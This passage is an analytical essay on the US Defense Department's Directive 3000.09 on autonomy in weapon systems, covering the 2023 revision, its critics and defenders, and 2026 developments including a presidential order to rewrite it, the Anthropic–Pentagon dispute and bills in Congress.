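Horowitz called the revisions "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He wanted to correct two misunderstandings. Campaigners thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the department believed the rules prohibited autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* emphasized American leadership in responsible policy, but also gave the ten-year deadline as a reason for the update.

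Lauren Kahn, a national security researcher, largely agrees with Horowitz in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Kahn traces part of the confusion to Human Rights Watch, which had described the 2012 directive as a "moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons. The directive never stopped anyone from developing them, and every Pentagon directive had the same ten-year life. Some defense leaders made a similar mistake, treating the review as a barrier.

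The texts support Horowitz on the main standard and the definitions. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is unchanged, and so is the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that the definition did change, because the Pentagon replaced "human operator" with "operator". But the new glossary defines an operator as "a person", so the edit makes no practical difference.

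The new exemptions are broader than "minor" suggests. Scharre notes that a supervised defensive weapon no longer needs people nearby who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles also lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in that clause. He said that if a robot dog carrying supplies wandered near enemy tanks, an automatic cannon on its back could fire at them without having gone through senior review. Enemy tanks count as equipment even though they have people inside.

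The supervisor's distance from the weapon matters most when communications fail. On Breaking Defense's reading, a networked weapon could still fire after its remote supervisor lost contact, which might stop a missile attack or repeat the mistaken launches by Patriot batteries in 2003. The exemption covers only weapons designed so that operators can intervene, so a careful reviewer could object to one that kept firing without a link. But no senior official has to examine that design if the program office decides that the exemption applies.

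Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers" by telling them what they had to do. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". They and Scharre agree that the process became easier to use but disagree about whether it should be.

It is still unclear how hard the review is. Horowitz describes it as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". Allen, writing about the 2012 version, called the process "incredibly rigorous" and thought perhaps the strongest proof was that no part of the department had even tried it. Both could be right, since a program might meet every item on the checklist and still struggle to get three very senior people to sign.

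### The human in the loop

Allen also noted that in 2021 the trade publication Breaking Defense repeated the Army officers' mistake about a human-in-the-loop rule by describing a human in the decision-making process as official policy.

Horowitz thinks some of the confusion comes from mixing up two kinds of decision. A person always authorizes the military operation but need not approve each shot. He also thinks the mistake is harmful, because developers who believe in a rule that doesn't exist may avoid building weapons that the Pentagon would allow. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use them.

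### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch welcomed the new limit on the area of an attack but found the directive inadequate overall. One of its complaints is that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. The directive does partly specify who decides, with the three officials responsible for weapons under senior review and the military services for the rest.

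Horowitz replies that the meaning of "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the setting. He would expect much closer oversight of an autonomous tank, which could encounter almost anything on the ground, than of a missile used against enemy aircraft in open sky. That is a good reason for a flexible standard, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon has no official set of worked examples like the ones Horowitz published after leaving.

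The group also objects to the waiver because it lets officials set aside the main safeguard when they are in a hurry. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the requirements for testing, for designs that allow human judgment and for compliance with the law of war stay in force. But the waiver has no expiry date, and the directive doesn't require a review after the emergency or public notice that a waiver exists.

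Secrecy makes both complaints harder to answer. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons and said only that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which ones the directive covered. The Pentagon has obvious reasons not to describe a secret weapon, but they apply much less to a yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers, which outsiders could use to tell whether the process works at all.

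Two of Human Rights Watch's objections to the wording are weaker. The group criticized the removal of the word "control", which it prefers because it covers physical action as well as mental judgment. The official replied that "control" had caused confusion about how it differed from "judgment". The main deletion concerned "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the new text still covers hackers as "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The group also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would ignore indirect harm to civilians. The official said the aim was to broaden the term, and the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

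The deeper disagreement is over whether to ban weapons that target people and weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch wants both banned, while the directive allows them if they pass review. Horowitz answers that a weapon unable to comply with the law of war would fail its legal review, and he considers it much harder to show that software can lawfully pick out individual fighters than enemy ships or planes. He adds that the United States rejects "meaningful human control" because many of today's guided weapons would not meet that standard. Legal review can catch an unlawful weapon, but it doesn't address the objection that a machine should never choose a human target, however accurate it is.

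### The argument that autonomy saves lives

Retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula takes the opposite view to Human Rights Watch. Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, contends that these weapons could make the use of force more ethical because better targeting allows smaller explosive charges, software doesn't get tired, hungry or vengeful, and an uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer before an attack. He also argues that a ban would restrain only the countries that obey it, and he does not expect Russia or China to do so.

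His best example comes from his own command over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999. Iraqi forces had put anti-aircraft weapons beside sites that the law of war protected, so he ordered attacks with bombs that contained no explosive. The attacks showed striking restraint, but they are evidence for precision rather than autonomy, because people chose the targets.

Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select targets. He is mistaken, because a drone that selects the irrigation truck has selected the wrong target. His case would be much stronger if software made fewer errors than human crews in trials with the same targets, decoys and civilians. The realistic testing that the directive requires could produce that evidence, at least for weapons that reach that stage. Critics who object in principle to machines choosing human targets would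 remain unconvinced.

### Signal and the rest of the trade press

Web searches by subject, directive number and reporters' names found no Signal article from 2012 to 2024 on the directive or on lethal autonomy. The searches did not include Signal's own archive, so the magazine may still have covered the subject. If it did, the searches don't show whom it quoted, whether it stated the rule correctly or whether it included critics.

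Other outlets covered the revision the day it came out and interviewed only Horowitz. DefenseScoop correctly described the working group as advisory. Breaking Defense reported that day that senior review would take the form of this group, although it also quoted Horowitz saying that the approval requirements had not changed. Its later article also drew on Klare, Wareham, Scharre and Kallenborn, and covered the loopholes that the first day's reports had missed.

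## 2025 and 2026: faster adoption of military AI and a new review of the directive

In early December 2026, the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 was still the latest version found in public searches, although President Donald Trump had ordered a new one by early September. The five ethical principles also remained official policy. But the Pentagon's leaders had made speed their priority, and the office that promotes the principles was badly short of staff. Members of Congress had proposed putting the rules on human judgment into law.

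### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum with the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). He also told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that is to meet monthly and can waive any "non-statutory" requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. That power could extend to the ethical principles and Directive 3000.09, which are department policy, not law.

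In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth called military AI a race and complained that the Pentagon's committees take months or years. He said the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm from AI that doesn't do quite what people intend. NPR quotes the speech in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). At a Senate hearing in April, he said the advantage from AI extends to "targeting cycles" and awareness of the battlefield, according to Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

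Supporters also argue that rules go out of date. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that innovation could overtake a new policy within six months, and that any discussion of the rules must include what adversaries are doing.

Slow committees are harmful, especially if an enemy fields better equipment in the meantime, but that is a better reason to cut meetings than to cut tests. If a drone's software mistakes farm trucks for rocket launchers and the military skips the test, soldiers will discover the fault in combat.

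On September 30 Hegseth announced the largest organizational change so far, a new four-star headquarters called Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that gives a planning team called Project Agincourt until October 1, 2027, to bring the command to an initial working state and until January 7 to nominate its first permanent commander. A new command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers without new legislation.

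The command's name may mislead, because its mission statement is mostly about building cheap "unmanned capabilities" quickly and in large numbers. Many drones have a remote pilot who picks every target, and the directive doesn't require senior review for those. A larger drone fleet doesn't necessarily mean more autonomous weapons, though it gives the military more machines that a software update could make autonomous.

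### The responsible AI office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's responsible AI work on October 14, 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department still defines responsible AI as its way of carrying out the ethical principles, and the CDAO still oversees it. By February the department had counted 378 uses of AI.

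The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The working council that Kathleen Hicks had put in charge of coordination in 2021 did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's audit. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

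The 2022 Pathway is also behind schedule. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that the department had finished 35 of the plan's 64 tasks (55%) by April 2026, against a target of 76% by the end of fiscal 2025. It adds that the CDAO had no measure of whether the finished tasks were working. The complaint that the principles lack criteria for judging whether they have been met therefore also applies to the plan for carrying them out.

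GAO also surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool. Most reported taking at least first steps toward the six tenets in Hicks's memorandum. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in using their project in real operations.

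The answer about requirements is discouraging because changing how the military writes them was one of the Pathway's main tasks, although the sample was only ten projects, some of them at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR why teams can fall short, saying, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's duties and meeting schedule and to deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither by October 22.

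### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Public searches have not turned up an updated text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version it hasn't published.

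The memorandum gives little indication of what should change. The update must take account of fast-moving AI, respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the administration's wider AI policy. The memorandum does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Trump accuses competitors of using autonomy "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but sets no standard for the human role. The Pentagon could keep, define or drop the old phrase and still comply.

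Part of the memorandum is stricter than the 2020 principles. It requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines robustness to include performance outside the conditions a system was built for. The Pentagon had cut "robustness" from the Defense Innovation Board's draft of the 2020 principles. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. If the new directive applied the controllability requirement literally to every weapon, it would be hard to approve a drone that flies out of radio range before it attacks.

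Civil liberties groups criticized the memorandum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what the Pentagon was considering for the update. He told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war".

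A defense official tried to reassure NOTUS by saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule. Army officers made the same mistake in 2021, but this official spoke while the department was under orders to rewrite the policy. The official may have meant that a person always authorizes the operation, which is Michael Horowitz's view, but most readers would take the statement as a promise that someone approves each attack.

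### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed about who may set limits on military AI. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon held that suppliers must accept any lawful use. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

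Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position presidential policy. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a supplier therefore could not withdraw a model on its own, even over safety concerns.

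The government reasonably worries that a supplier could switch off a tool in the middle of a war. But "any lawful use" offers little reassurance to someone who objects to fully autonomous weapons, because the US directive, which is less strict than Anthropic's condition was, already allows them after review.

### The bills in Congress

In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) tells the two armed services committees that if Congress put the directive's rules into law, the Pentagon could not remove them by itself and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. ARI objects that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the directive "can be rewritten anytime" without a vote. Horowitz is less worried about a rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he told NOTUS that it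 would be useful for Congress to pass a law keeping people central to decisions on the use of force.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included such language in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The language would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design and use the weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

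O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit the provision containing the second phrase to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. Liang traces most of the text to a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee approved the whole defense bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency.

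The amendment's quoted wording repeats the directive's standard, which already allows weapons that choose their own targets. It therefore does less than O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe. They write that the amendment would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Elsewhere, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

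The Senate text sets more demanding technical requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and must record how it selected targets. The bill would also make the senior review a legal requirement, create a database of failures and near misses, and ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's independent test office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

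The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and leaves more decisions to the department.

In July three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, proposed a separate bill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes its purpose as ensuring that people make the final decision when the US military uses lethal force. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) is looser, calling for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" in any decision to use an autonomous weapon system to kill. Because these are alternatives, a commander who oversaw a weapon without approving its individual attacks might comply.

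Another clause could restrict autonomous weapons much more. For five years, it would require a commander or operator to verify any target against a second source that doesn't rely on AI. If a drone is sent to attack any rocket launchers it finds in a ten-kilometer square, nobody can verify its targets in advance because nobody knows which launchers it will find. Read strictly, the clause would rule out such a drone, which the directive permits after review.

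The Senate defense bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in the summer. Searches up to early December found no later report that Congress had enacted either committee's language or the separate House bill.

### Where human judgment comes in

In the early days of the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put more of the blame on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for identifying targets, and on the officials behind it. The school had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and Baker argued that nobody had updated the database.

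Directive 3000.09 is a poor fit for a case like this because, on Baker's account, the mistake was in the target data before anyone fired. A semi-autonomous missile that is exempt from senior review can hit exactly where it was aimed and still destroy a school because a person accepted a bad recommendation.

Noah Tan, writing in Just Security during the 90-day review, wants the Pentagon to clarify its definitions without starting again. One problem is AI that advises commanders or plans attacks without being part of any particular weapon. Another is the term "specific target group". Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one and, if it may, whether an operator has still selected the targets. The Pentagon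 could settle that with a worked example in the new directive, perhaps with a limit on how far and how long the drones may search.

Planning software is harder to fit under weapons rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring tools like Maven under those rules. But such software may change every few weeks. If each change needed approval from three senior officials, the military would either stop improving the software or find ways around the review.

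In an Army War College monograph, Brennan Deveraux instead proposes that the department specify what judgment commanders must exercise at each stage of an engagement. In the case of the Iranian school, that might have required commanders to check how old the target data was, whatever kind of missile the crew was firing.

Requiring people to check AI-assisted decisions does little if they don't have time to do it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Claude reportedly helped US forces carry out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people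 can work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before. The Pentagon could answer the critics with figures on how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject a target.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes a strong case for keeping the final decision with a person. In August 2009, Ramos was leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

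Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake. He would let software inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Horowitz draws a similar distinction between an autonomous tank and an air-to-air missile.

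His story is better evidence about responsibility than about accuracy. An experienced leader with good information still ordered fire on the wrong place. Someone like David Deptula could use that as an argument for machines, but a machine could not have answered for the mistake. Ramos also argues that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment on the ground, however much data or computing power it has. That is a strong prediction about a fast-moving technology, and trials with realistic civilians and decoys would test it better than one battle can.

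### Signal's headlines

Signal covered the same push for autonomy. Its headlines from these years include "DOW, Army Advance Secretary's Main Priority: Autonomy" and "Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming". A third, "Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E", is about test and evaluation, which the Senate bill would expand and the Pentagon's budget request would cut. It is unclear from the headlines whether the articles mention the ethical principles or Directive 3000.09.
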